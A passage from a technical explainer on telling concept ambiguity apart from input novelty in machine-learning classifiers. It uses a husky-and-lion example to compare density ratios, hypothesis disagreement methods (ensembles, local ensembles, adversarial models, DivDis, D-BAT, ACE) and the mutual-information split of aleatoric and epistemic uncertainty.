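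These are also the plain densities in y. Using density alone is the same as using a ratio whose reference is constant in the chosen coordinates. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, trace this interpretation to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. They object to describing likelihood ratios as a patch for a broken method, since the ratio is the best possible score if foreign inputs come from q.

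That condition is hard to meet because users seldom know where foreign inputs will come from. Researchers have based q on large collections of miscellaneous pictures, randomly altered copies of the training data, and the output length of a file compressor. For the husky in the desert, a natural choice is a source in which animals and backgrounds vary independently, so that each pair has probability 1/4. The ratio p/q is then 2 for the two training pairs and 0 for the two missing ones, and its logarithm is the PMI from before.

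Renaming categories doesn't change their frequencies, so frequencies avoid the problem with coordinates, but merging or splitting categories does change them. If sand and snowfields were both catalogued as "open ground", our picture would be grouped with 500 other huskies on open ground.

### How much two good hypotheses can disagree

In the catalogue of pairs, the rules disagree only where the frequency is 0. That follows from how well they fit. Suppose hypotheses h₁ and h₂ each err on at most a share ε of the training distribution. Wherever they give different answers, at most one of them matches the label, so at least one is wrong. The inputs on which they disagree therefore all lie among the errors of h₁ or the errors of h₂:

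P(h₁ ≠ h₂) ≤ P(h₁ errs) + P(h₂ errs) ≤ 2ε

Two hypotheses that each have 1% error on the labelled training distribution can disagree on at most 2% of it. If both have zero error, they can disagree only on inputs with zero probability under that distribution, such as huskies in deserts and lions in snow.

The bound refers to errors on the whole training distribution, so a density estimate would catch every case of concept ambiguity as novelty only if it described that distribution in full detail. (A novel input need not be ambiguous, as the infrared lion showed.) In practice, there are four common ways for hypotheses to disagree about a familiar input.

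**Too few labels.** Hypotheses in the well-fitting set do well on the labelled examples, which are only a sample of the distribution. If one kind of picture makes up 0.001 of what the camera produces, the chance that 1,000 independent draws include none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. When that happens, two hypotheses that differ only on these pictures can both fit every label. If the camera then takes a million photographs, they will disagree on about 1,000 of them. Getting the chance of a miss below 5% takes about 3,000 labels. With 100 such kinds of picture, 1,000 labels would miss about 37 kinds on average, so well-fitting hypotheses could disagree on 3.7% of the camera's output. A density estimate fitted to the same 1,000 photographs also has no examples of the missing kinds, but with a wide bandwidth it can still give them high density because similar pictures are nearby.

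**Noisy labels.** With ε = 0.1, the bound allows two hypotheses to disagree on 20% of inputs, and this can happen. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures are so blurred that the annotators labelled them at random. One hypothesis answers 1 on all 200 and another answers 0. Each is wrong on about 100, an error of 10%, and they disagree on all 200, no matter how common blurred pictures are. Noise spread evenly over the pictures allows much less disagreement. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong at random, and a hypothesis departs from the correct rule on a share d of inputs. On those inputs it matches 10% of the labels and the correct rule matches 90%, so its error is higher by 0.8d. If its error may exceed the correct rule's by at most 0.02, d can be at most 2.5%.

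A user might judge familiarity against a larger unlabelled collection, such as 100,000 photographs from the web, of which 5,000 show huskies in deserts. Even a detector that counts pairs would then classify the picture as familiar. The bound does not apply to those 5,000 photographs, because no label constrains either rule on them. Anyone who uses a few labels to train a classifier on features from a web-trained model is in roughly this position.

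A coarse representation that records only the background maps the husky in the desert to the same point as 500 lions. The contested pictures have zero mass, but the point they share with the lions has mass 1/2, so they appear familiar. The warmth-and-brightness detector has this problem, and a trained network can too if its features mostly reflect the background.

### Familiar backgrounds, foreign objects

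Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested how coarse features affect novelty detectors. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds and varied the share r of birds shown against their usual background. Their foreign inputs were either scenes of water or land from a dataset of places, or unrelated pictures such as house numbers.

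At r = 0.7, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, a detector based on the network's outputs accepted 37% of the unrelated pictures and 74% of the water and land scenes. The Mahalanobis score accepted under 1% of the unrelated pictures but 69% of the scenes. The network labelled 94% of the water scenes "waterbird". In a similar experiment on hair colour, where grey-haired people in the training set were mostly men, the network labelled 87% of bald men grey-haired.

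Ming and colleagues conclude that stronger correlation makes detection worse. Acceptance of the scenes rose from 60% at r = 0.5 to 74% at r = 0.9, but there were only four runs, and their results varied by about 12 points. The 60% figure is more informative, because at r = 0.5 the background carries no information about the bird. A shared background therefore makes scenes hard to reject even when it doesn't help the network classify birds. Unlike the husky in the desert, these scenes have no correct label, since a lake without a bird is neither a waterbird nor a landbird.

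### Experiments that recombine the parts

To find out what a new combination does on its own, an experimenter has to keep the parts familiar. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, did this with questions about films that a model had to translate into database queries. They generated 239,357 questions from a set of rules and recorded which rules, or atoms, and which combinations of rules, or compounds, went into each. They then divided the questions into training and test sets so that the atoms had nearly the same frequencies in both while the compounds differed as much as possible. For two sets of frequencies p (training) and q (test), their divergence is

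D = 1 − Σ pᵏ q¹⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over atoms or compounds. It is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 when nothing overlaps. They set the exponent k to 0.5 for atoms. For compounds they used 0.1, which makes it matter more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often. If we train on lions in deserts and huskies in snow and test on the other two pairs, the atom divergence is 0 and the compound divergence is 1, the most extreme split possible.

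The training and test sets of film questions had an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7. Three kinds of neural network scored 97% to 99% on randomly sampled test questions and 15% to 19% on the new compounds. On a simpler dataset of navigation commands, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 1% and 6%. Across many splits of the film questions, compound divergence accounted for over 80% of the variation in accuracy. The difference in length between training and test examples, a known source of difficulty, accounted for 11% to 22%. A follow-up, *-CFQ* (2020), notes that accuracy also falls as compound divergence rises for networks designed to handle new combinations.

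A detector that monitored only the atoms would have registered almost no change while accuracy fell by 80 points. These models were small by present standards, so we can infer little about current models from the exact figures. It is also unclear whether the failures are cases of concept ambiguity, because we don't know how many other reasonable hypotheses fitted the 96,000 training questions. On one split, 68% of the errors were on the same questions for all three networks, so the networks may share a bias toward certain wrong hypotheses.

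Results for larger models are more mixed. Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an object for CLIP to name and a second object. CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower on the pairs with the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI) in its training captions than on those with the highest, and the gap was only slightly smaller for the largest of the four models. Pasting a small picture of an unlikely second object into a real photograph lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. Further training on pictures edited in this way nearly closed the gap on other edited pictures, but made little difference on the generated ones.

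Wiedemer and colleagues found nearly the opposite. When CLIP had to retrieve the picture that matched a caption, it did about as well on combinations absent from its training data as on those present. The frequencies of the individual objects predicted its success. Both results can hold because the tests differ. Wiedemer and colleagues used real photographs, whose combinations are at least plausible, and their highlighted figures count a retrieval as successful if the right picture was among the top ten. Qu and Xie included pairs that hardly ever occur and asked for the one correct name. Unless we know more about the model, a pair's absence from the training data is only a weak predictor of failure.

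Fu and Liu (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* that language models trained to imitate correct outputs overfit the combinations frequent in training, and that rewarding correct final answers instead improves performance on new combinations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) gives a condition under which familiar reasoning steps combine without contradiction. The condition fails when two steps must fit under the same higher-level choice but have never shared one in training. In the paper's experiments, practising missing skills in isolation did not restore performance on deep problems, and the models needed examples that combined the skills.

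### Which combinations are enough

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image models from scratch on a controlled share of all combinations of two features. More pictures of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on the missing ones, whereas a greater variety of combinations did. With enough variety, the networks' internal features became additive, so that the vector for a picture was roughly the sum of one vector for each of its properties. For our animals, additivity would mean

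z(husky, desert) = z(husky, snow) + z(lion, desert) − z(lion, snow)

Three of the pairs then determine the fourth. The lion and husky data supply only two.

A sequel, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), extends the count to k yes-or-no properties. Under its assumptions, 1 + k combinations are enough if one is a starting point and each of the others differs from it in exactly one property. The properties must also change the features in perpendicular directions. Lions in deserts and huskies in snow differ in both properties, so they don't qualify. Adding labelled pictures of huskies in deserts would complete the set, because they differ from the lions in deserts only in animal and from the huskies in snow only in background. Existing models only partly have this structure. Widely used image models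 scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means perfectly additive, and those with higher scores did better on unseen combinations.

The additive picture also shows how a classifier chooses between rules A and B when its labels cannot. Let a be the change in features from husky to lion, and b the change from snow to desert. Suppose all pictures of one kind share a single feature vector. The training data are then two points that differ by a + b. If a standard linear layer on top of these features trains for long enough, it settles on the boundary with the widest margin, which lies halfway between the points and perpendicular to a + b. Measured from that boundary, the husky in the desert has the score

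(a + b) · (b − a) / 2 = (|b|² − |a|²) / 2

If the background changes the features more than the animal does, the score is positive and the classifier outputs 1, as rule B does. For example, with |b| = 2 and |a| = 1, the score is 1.5. Training that layer a hundred times on the same features would give the same output every time, even though rules A and B fit the labels equally well.

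## Measuring disagreement among hypotheses that fit

Measuring disagreement takes at least two hypotheses, and a network that gives the same output after every training run supplies only one. The user chooses a collection of hypotheses H and a tolerance δ, finds several members of the well-fitting set, and scores how far apart their answers are on the new input. Finding members that follow different rules is the hard part, because a method can easily return twenty versions of rule B and none of rule A.

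Scoring is simpler. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, add up the gaps between all pairs of hypotheses:

Σ |hᵢ(x) − hⱼ(x)|, over all pairs i ≠ j

A sum or average of this kind depends on how many copies of each hypothesis the user has. If 99 of 100 hypotheses are variants of rule B and one is rule A, only 2% of the pairs disagree about the husky in the desert. Mutual information, another common score, has the same problem because it also averages over the collection. The largest gap between any two hypotheses would reveal the disagreement about the husky, and it is closer to the definition of the disagreement signal, which requires only one disagreeing pair. However, one badly trained hypothesis can then produce a high score.

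### From version spaces to underspecification

Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977) described an algorithm that represents all the rules consistent with the training data so far and eliminates those that conflict with each new example. The surviving rules can vote on a new input. In *Partial Classification Example*, Vidal shows six surviving rules voting on four new days, each described by its weather. The rules are unanimous on two days. They split three to three on another, which Vidal marks as unknown, and four to two on the last, where Vidal goes with the majority. The disagreement signal would fire on both days with a split vote.

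A single wrong label can eliminate every rule from a version space, as the textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* points out. Allowing some error avoids this problem. Researchers call the resulting set a Rashomon set, after the film about witnesses who give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) sets the cutoff at the lowest loss found plus a margin, much like the definition of the well-fitting set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) instead allows a margin above the error of a chosen reference model, and measures errors on test data. Using test data can help with large networks, which may memorise their training labels and so all reach zero training error. It doesn't help with rules A and B, because held-out pictures of the same two kinds cannot separate them.

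*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) calls listing every hypothesis that fits generally intractable and describes sampling and searching as alternatives. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore uses the term "empirical Rashomon set" for the near-optimal models that a particular choice of training procedures can reach. These models may all agree only because the procedures share a bias.

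In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues apply the idea to a whole training pipeline. They call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from structural failure, in which the rule people want cannot get the best score on that distribution. One of their examples of structural failure is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the rest of the image, in which case a classifier that ignored them would be less accurate.

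To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues train the same model with different random seeds and run stress tests on the copies, using inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. The copies should all fail in the same way if the failure is structural, but may fail differently if the pipeline is underspecified. The researchers found that copies failed differently in computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records.

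The lion and husky data match neither description well. Rule A fits the data just as well while ignoring the background, so the failure isn't structural. But if training leads to something like rule B for every seed, the models will all fail in the same way, and comparing them won't show that rule A was available.

### Random seeds

A classifier with only two weights shows how this can happen. Let a be 1 for a lion and −1 for a husky, and let b be 2 for a desert and −2 for snow, so that the background changes the features twice as much as the animal does. The classifier computes

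s(x) = w₁a + w₂b

and answers 1 if s is positive and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the squared error, with a target of 1 for lions in deserts and −1 for huskies in snow. Those pictures have features (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit perfectly. The weights (1, 0) are rule A and (0, ½) are rule B. The husky in the desert has features (−1, 2), so s is −1 under rule A and 1 under rule B.

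A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights. In the two-weight classifier, training moves the weights only along the direction (1, 2). A run that starts from zero ends at (0.2, 0.4) and gives the husky in the desert a score of 0.6, so it answers 1. If each starting weight is instead random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the husky's final score varies across runs with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Only about one run in 2,500 answers 0, so the members of an ensemble of ten would almost certainly all agree. If the animal and the background had features of equal size, about half the runs would answer 0.

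Deep ensembles assume that different random starts are enough to reach the hypotheses that matter. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks on handwritten digits in which each of the ten digits had its own colour. On randomly coloured digits, the networks' accuracy was 12%, close to chance, and it varied by less than a percentage point between runs. The networks had evidently learned colour and ignored shape in every run.

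In *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) argue that gradient descent, the usual training method, starts with the features most correlated with the label and rarely finds solutions far from them. They compared ensembles on a set of foreign pictures that standard classifiers confidently assign to familiar classes. An ensemble made by retraining only a network's last layer had an AUROC of 0.56, worse than the 0.63 from the entropy of a single network's prediction. An ensemble of networks of different sizes reached 0.71. Varying the architecture seems to help more than varying the seed of one layer, although performance on foreign pictures is only indirect evidence about concept ambiguity.

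### Flat directions around one trained model

The method that Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) present in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* needs only one trained model. They define extrapolation as underdetermined prediction, meaning that many different predictions for an input are equally consistent with the training data and the choice of model. This definition is close to concept ambiguity and doesn't refer to input density.

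Their method finds directions in which the weights can move without changing the training loss much. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The score is

E(x) = ‖Uᵀg(x)‖

where the columns of U are the flat directions, those with eigenvalues near zero, and g(x) is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. For small random movements along the flat directions, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the predictions. For the husky in the desert, the calculation goes as follows:

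1. Train the two-weight classifier once from zero, which gives weights of (0.2, 0.4).
2. Compute the Hessian of the mean squared error. It has an eigenvalue of 10 along (1, 2)/√5 and an eigenvalue of 0 along (2, −1)/√5, so the second of these directions is flat.
3. Find the gradient of s for the new picture. Since s is linear in the weights, the gradient is simply the picture's features, (−1, 2).
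4. Project the gradient onto the flat direction. The result is (−2 − 2)/√5, so the score is 4/√5, or about 1.79.

The ordinary lion has features (1, 2), so its projection is (2 − 2)/√5 = 0. The method therefore flags the husky even though its answer would have been the same with almost every random seed.

Deep networks have many more weights, so the user has to decide how small an eigenvalue counts as flat. Madras and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot fully replace an ensemble, because it explores only the neighbourhood of one solution, and a network that sorts by animal may be far from one that sorts by background. On four small tabular datasets, the scores correlated at 0.50 to 0.87 with the spread of predictions across twenty separately trained networks.

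Madras and colleagues ran the test most like the lions and huskies example, using photographs of celebrities. They picked a label, such as "male", and a second attribute, such as wearing glasses, and kept only training pictures that had both or neither. The trained network misclassified 90% to 98% of the pictures that had one without the other, so it had relied almost entirely on the wrong attribute. The task was to score those contested pictures higher than the rest.

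With "male" as the label, a variant of the score based on the gradient of the loss had an AUROC of 0.77 for glasses and 0.68 for hats. Distances to the nearest neighbour reached at most 0.59. But the network's lack of confidence, which takes no extra computation, did almost as well, at 0.74 and 0.68. With "attractive" as the label, the loss variant was slightly worse than guessing. The original variant reached 0.52 and 0.58 with that label, but only 0.36 for glasses with "male". A user would need some labelled contested pictures to know which variant to trust, and with those pictures would need the detector much less.

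### Searching for a model that changes one answer

Schweighofer and colleagues look directly for a hypothesis that contradicts the trained model on the input in question. Given a model with weights w and a new input x, they search for weights w̃ that

maximise D(p(y|x, w), p(y|x, w̃)), subject to loss(w̃) ≤ loss(w) + γ

where D measures the distance between the two predictions and the loss is the training loss. They call the result an adversarial model. The slack γ plays the part of the tolerance δ, with loss in place of error.

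With γ = 0.01, the search in the two-weight classifier can move the ordinary lion's score only between 0.9 and 1.1, because any larger change would spoil the fit to the 500 training pictures like it. The search can move the score of the husky in the desert without limit, and the weights (1, 0) reverse the answer without raising the loss.

In a deep network, the search gradually raises the penalty for exceeding the allowed loss. Schweighofer and colleagues run one search for each possible class, because repeated searches without a target tended to find models with similar predictions. On the foreign pictures that the last-layer ensemble failed on, the method had an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.71 for the networks of different sizes. It was also better at detecting the original network's mistakes on familiar classes (0.90 against 0.78). The two methods tied on a set of natural pictures that classifiers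 tend to get wrong.

The search has to start again for every new input, which requires a lot of computing in a system that receives millions of them. On the two special picture sets, though, the search took less computing than training one more network for the ensemble.

If H includes rules that change their answer on just one photograph, the search will find an adversary for any input. Schweighofer and colleagues limit which weights can change, for instance by searching only over the last layer's weights. This excludes many such rules, but it can also exclude rule A if the earlier layers have discarded the animal's features.

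### Training for disagreement on unlabelled inputs

Another approach is to collect unlabelled pictures on which the rules might differ, perhaps from the place where the classifier will be used. The user trains two hypotheses to fit the labelled pictures and adds a loss term that pushes their predictions apart on the unlabelled ones. For an unlabelled picture, h₁ and h₂ are the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to answer 1.

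DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, uses a network with a shared body and a separate output, or head, for each hypothesis. Its loss is

fit(h₁) + fit(h₂) + λ₁ · I(h₁; h₂) + λ₂ · R

Here, fit is the ordinary training loss on the labelled pictures. I is the mutual information between the two heads' answers across the unlabelled pictures, which is zero if the answers are independent. R is a penalty that stops a head from giving nearly every unlabelled picture the same answer. Lee and colleagues prefer independence to maximum disagreement because a head that always contradicts another would disagree with it completely while relying on the same features.

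D-BAT, from Pagliardini and colleagues, does push for maximum disagreement. It trains h₁ in the ordinary way, then trains h₂ to minimise

fit(h₂) + α · average of −log[h₁(1 − h₂) + (1 − h₁)h₂]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the hypotheses give different answers. Pagliardini and colleagues study essentially the lion and husky problem, with two yes-or-no features that both match the label perfectly in training. They prove that if the first model uses one feature, and the unlabelled data contain the combinations missing from training, the second model will use the other.

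The third method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), comes from Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. It pushes for disagreement on only some of the unlabelled pictures. How many depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the concepts differ. The user supplies a lower bound for the mix rate, r̄. Out of N unlabelled pictures, ACE selects the k = N·r̄/2 that seem most likely to get 0 from the first head and 1 from the second, and the k most likely to get the reverse. Its loss is

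fit(h₁) + fit(h₂) + λ · { average over the first k of [−log(1 − h₁) − log h₂] + average over the other k of [−log h₁ − log(1 − h₂)] }

Suppose the 1,000 unlabelled pictures include 50 huskies in deserts and 50 lions in snow, and the rest resemble the training pictures. The mix rate of rules A and B is then 0.1. Early in training, the heads might give a husky in a desert probabilities of 0.55 and 0.70 for answer 1. The chance that the first head answers 0 and the second answers 1 is then 0.45 × 0.70, or about 0.32. For an ordinary lion that gets 0.98 from both heads, it is about 0.02. So the method selects the husky ahead of the lion, and training pushes the first head toward 0 and the second toward 1 on pictures like the husky's. If training succeeds, one head sorts by animal and the other by background, and the gap between their answers on the husky approaches 1.

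### What the mix rate does to each method

The table gives the penalty that each extra term assigns to the desired pair, rules A and B, before any weighting. The calculations use natural logarithms and assume that each rule gives its answer a probability of 0.99, that lions and huskies are equally common, and that half of the contested pictures are huskies in deserts. The numbers are comparable only within a column.

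| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

DivDis does not penalise the correct pair of rules at a mix rate of 0.5, where one rule's answer gives no information about the other's. D-BAT's penalty is close to zero only if the rules disagree on every unlabelled picture. ACE's penalty stays close to zero as long as the true mix rate is no lower than the bound. If the bound is too high, ACE also pushes the heads apart on pictures where the rules agree. Daniels and colleagues prove that each method can give the correct concepts the lowest possible penalty only under the corresponding condition.

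They tested the methods on six datasets in which two concepts matched the training labels perfectly. These included birds against land and water backgrounds, hair colour and sex, and pairs of sentences in which negation went with contradiction. They set the mix rate to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and trained with three random seeds for each setting. They then measured how much better the heads captured both concepts than ordinary training did.

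The results mostly followed the theory. DivDis had its best results at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, and both got worse as the mix rate moved away from those values. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1. With a bound of 0.5, it beat them at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower ones. ACE with the 0.1 bound also got worse as the mix rate rose, which doesn't follow from the table. This is probably because a low penalty for the right pair of hypotheses doesn't rule out other pairs. When all 1,000 unlabelled pictures are contested, a bound of 0.1 requires disagreement on only 100 of them, and many pairs meet that requirement.

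ACE's own developers ran this comparison and gave each D-BAT model half the training epochs because D-BAT trains its models one after the other. They also used test labels to decide which head matched which concept. But Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, had already found the same best mix rates for DivDis and D-BAT. They used images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a car or truck. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the mix rate moved away from the best value, and adding hypotheses or adjusting the weight on disagreement did not recover the lost accuracy.

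The user doesn't know the mix rate in advance, since finding it would require knowing both concepts. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with several bounds and choosing the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. This worked very well on artificial datasets and moderately well on realistic ones, but they chose the cutoff for "noticeably" after seeing the true mix rates.

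D-BAT's accuracy also depends on what the unlabelled pictures show. Pagliardini and colleagues used similar pictures of digits joined to cars or trucks, on which ordinary training scored 50%, no better than guessing. D-BAT scored 73% when the unlabelled pictures also showed cars and trucks, but only 58% when they showed frogs, cats and other things.

Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when telling labelled data from unlabelled data is easier than learning another feature. If every unlabelled picture came from an infrared camera, the second hypothesis could match rule B on ordinary photographs and reverse it on infrared ones. It would fit all 1,000 labels and disagree as much as the loss requires. The resulting detector would flag the infrared lion, but might well miss an ordinary photograph of a husky in a desert. Daniels and colleagues report a similar limitation for ACE. Unlabelled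 pictures for these methods should therefore recombine familiar animals and backgrounds without changing the camera.

### Disagreement depends on the hypothesis class

Novelty depends on the representation, and disagreement depends in a similar way on H. Suppose the two-weight classifier gets a third feature, which is 1 if the animal looks tawny and −1 if it doesn't. This brings in the earlier rule about tawny animals, which fits every training label but answers 0 for the infrared lion. Recomputing the local-ensemble scores gives:

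| Photograph | Animal and background | Animal, background and tawny |
|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert | 0 | 0 |
| Husky in desert | 1.79 | 2.31 |
| Lion in desert, infrared | 0 | 1.83 |

Both columns use the same photographs and labels and differ only in hypothesis class. Anyone who reports that hypotheses agree on an input should therefore say which hypotheses they considered and how they found them.

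Enlarging H and collecting more hypotheses isn't a complete answer either, because a diverse collection is useful only if the training method also favours sensible rules. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n unlabelled inputs with yes-or-no labels, there can be 2n − 1 hypotheses that all fit the training data, agree pairwise on at most half of the inputs, and are all no better than guessing. For example, suppose the inputs are a husky in a desert and a lion in snow, so n = 2, and rule A is correct, so the right answers are 0 and 1. Three hypotheses could answer (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0). Any two agree on at most one picture, and none gets more than one right.

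Much of that preference comes from the network's architecture and its earlier training on other data. Benoit and colleagues tried DivDis and D-BAT with a range of networks on a dataset of birds and one of household objects, and the best network beat the second best by 10 to 20 points. No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on a standard image benchmark poorly predicted which would do well. Increasing the number of hypotheses from two to five did not close the gap.

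The best architecture can also change with the unlabelled data. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled pictures fixed and ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled ones. With one set, a simple fully connected network scored 89% and a ResNet18, a common image network, scored 57%. With the other set, the fully connected network scored 55% and the ResNet18 scored 77%.

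## What mutual information and the aleatoric–epistemic split report

Several hypotheses give several predictions for the same input, and users usually want one number to summarize them. The most common choice is mutual information, which researchers use to split the uncertainty about an answer into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain if we knew the correct hypothesis, and the rest is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman relay the example of a weather forecaster, who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess from little data. The uncertainty about rain in the 50% forecast is aleatoric, and the uncertainty about the 20% figure is epistemic.

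The split is popular because it seems to show what to do next. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) gives the standard advice that more data will not help if the uncertainty is mainly aleatoric, but better data or models could help if epistemic uncertainty is high. That advice is only partly right for rules A and B, because more pictures of the same two kinds would not help.

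### Deriving the split

Entropy measures how uncertain an answer is. If the probability of answer 1 is p, the entropy in bits is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5.

Write Y for the answer on some input and Θ for the unknown correct hypothesis. We can count the uncertainty about the pair in either order, starting with the hypothesis or with the answer, and the total has to be the same:

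H(Θ) + E[H(Y|Θ)] = H(Y) + E[H(Θ|Y)]

Mutual information, I(Y;Θ), is the amount by which seeing the answer would reduce the uncertainty about the hypothesis, H(Θ) − E[H(Θ|Y)]. Rearranging gives

H(Y) = E[H(Y|Θ)] + I(Y;Θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty, E[H(Y|Θ)] is the aleatoric part, and I(Y;Θ) is the epistemic part. To compute them, suppose hypothesis i gives answer 1 a probability pᵢ, and the user gives hypothesis i a weight qᵢ. The averaged prediction is p̄ = Σ qᵢpᵢ, and

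I(Y;Θ) = h(p̄) − Σ qᵢ h(pᵢ)

For two equally weighted hypotheses with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mean p̄ is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each hypothesis alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

| Belief about the probability of answer 1 | Total | Aleatoric | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 0, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
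| 0.5 for certain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

In the last row, the aleatoric part is the average of h(p) over the whole interval, 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72. All four beliefs average to 0.5, so the averaged prediction alone is not enough to tell them apart.

The husky in the desert belongs in the top row because rule A gives it 0 and rule B gives it 1. A picture so blurred that every hypothesis gives it 0.5 belongs in the third row. With the earlier collection of 99 variants of rule B and one rule A, all weighted equally, the husky's mutual information drops from 1 bit to 0.08 bits.

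### Conflict and ignorance

The bottom row of the table is awkward. A learner that has seen no data would normally spread its belief evenly, so its epistemic uncertainty should be as high as possible. Its mutual information is only 0.28, while a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two gets the maximum. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, conclude that mutual information measures divergence or conflict more than ignorance. An equivalent formula shows why:

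I(Y;Θ) = Σ qᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one prediction is from another. When belief is spread evenly, many hypotheses give probabilities near 0.5, which hardly differ from the average, whereas two hypotheses with confident, opposite predictions are as far from the average as possible.

Wimmer and colleagues tested the entropy-based measures against six requirements.

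| Requirement | Entropy-based measures |
|---|---|
| A0. No kind of uncertainty is negative | Met |
| A1. Epistemic uncertainty is zero if all belief is on one probability | Met |
| A2. Total and epistemic uncertainty are highest for an even spread | Mutual information fails |
| A3. Widening a belief around the same average raises total and epistemic uncertainty | Total entropy doesn't rise; mutual information does |
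| A4. Moving a belief toward 0.5 without changing its spread raises total and aleatoric uncertainty | Total entropy rises; the aleatoric part may not |
| A5. Moving a belief without changing its spread leaves epistemic uncertainty alone | Mutual information fails |

The entry for A3 differs from the paper, which lists mutual information as failing there too. The paper's listing appears to be a mistake. Widening a belief around the same average leaves h(p̄) unchanged and, because h curves downward, lowers the average of the separate entropies, so the difference between them, which is the mutual information, rises. The paper's example doesn't test A3, because it compares a belief split between 0.45 and 0.95 with an even spread from 0 to 1, which moves the average from 0.7 to 0.5. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), a later paper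 by several of the same researchers, proves that A3 holds for a measure that equals twice the mutual information when there are two labels.

Mutual information does fail A5. Two hypotheses at 0.3 and 0.7 have a mutual information of 0.12 bits, while two at 0.6 and 1.0, the same distance apart, have 0.24. The paper's own example is less persuasive. It shifts a uniform distribution from 0.3–0.7 to 0.45–0.85 and reports an increase from 0.04 to 0.08, but the integrals give 0.039 and 0.043.

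Sale and colleagues concede that A2 is controversial, particularly in statistics and decision theory, but they defend the measure in terms of losses. Suppose a forecaster's loss is −log₂ of the probability they gave to the right answer. The lowest loss they can expect, given their current beliefs, is the total entropy. If they learned the correct hypothesis first, they could expect to lose only the aleatoric part. Mutual information is the difference, the expected extra loss from not knowing the hypothesis. On this view, 0.28 is the right value for an evenly spread belief, because the true probability will often be somewhere in the middle, where knowing it doesn't help much in predicting the answer.

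If the penalty is squared error, the same argument gives variance in place of entropy. The epistemic part for one label is then the variance of the pᵢ, which is 0.25 when rival hypotheses give 1 and 0, and 0.083 when the pᵢ are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Variance satisfies A5 but still ranks conflict above ignorance. Using it instead of mutual information also makes little difference to detection. With networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC was 0.761 for variance and 0.760 for mutual information.

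ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes competing schools of thought on what epistemic uncertainty is. Two confident models that disagree have the maximum epistemic uncertainty if it means disagreement among the remaining models, but almost none if it means the number of models that remain possible. A third school uses the density of the training data, and would need to know how many examples lie near the input before giving an answer. Disagreement is the right thing to measure for finding concept ambiguity, so the score should peak when rules A and B conflict on the husky. But it is a poor measure of how much a learner still has to learn.

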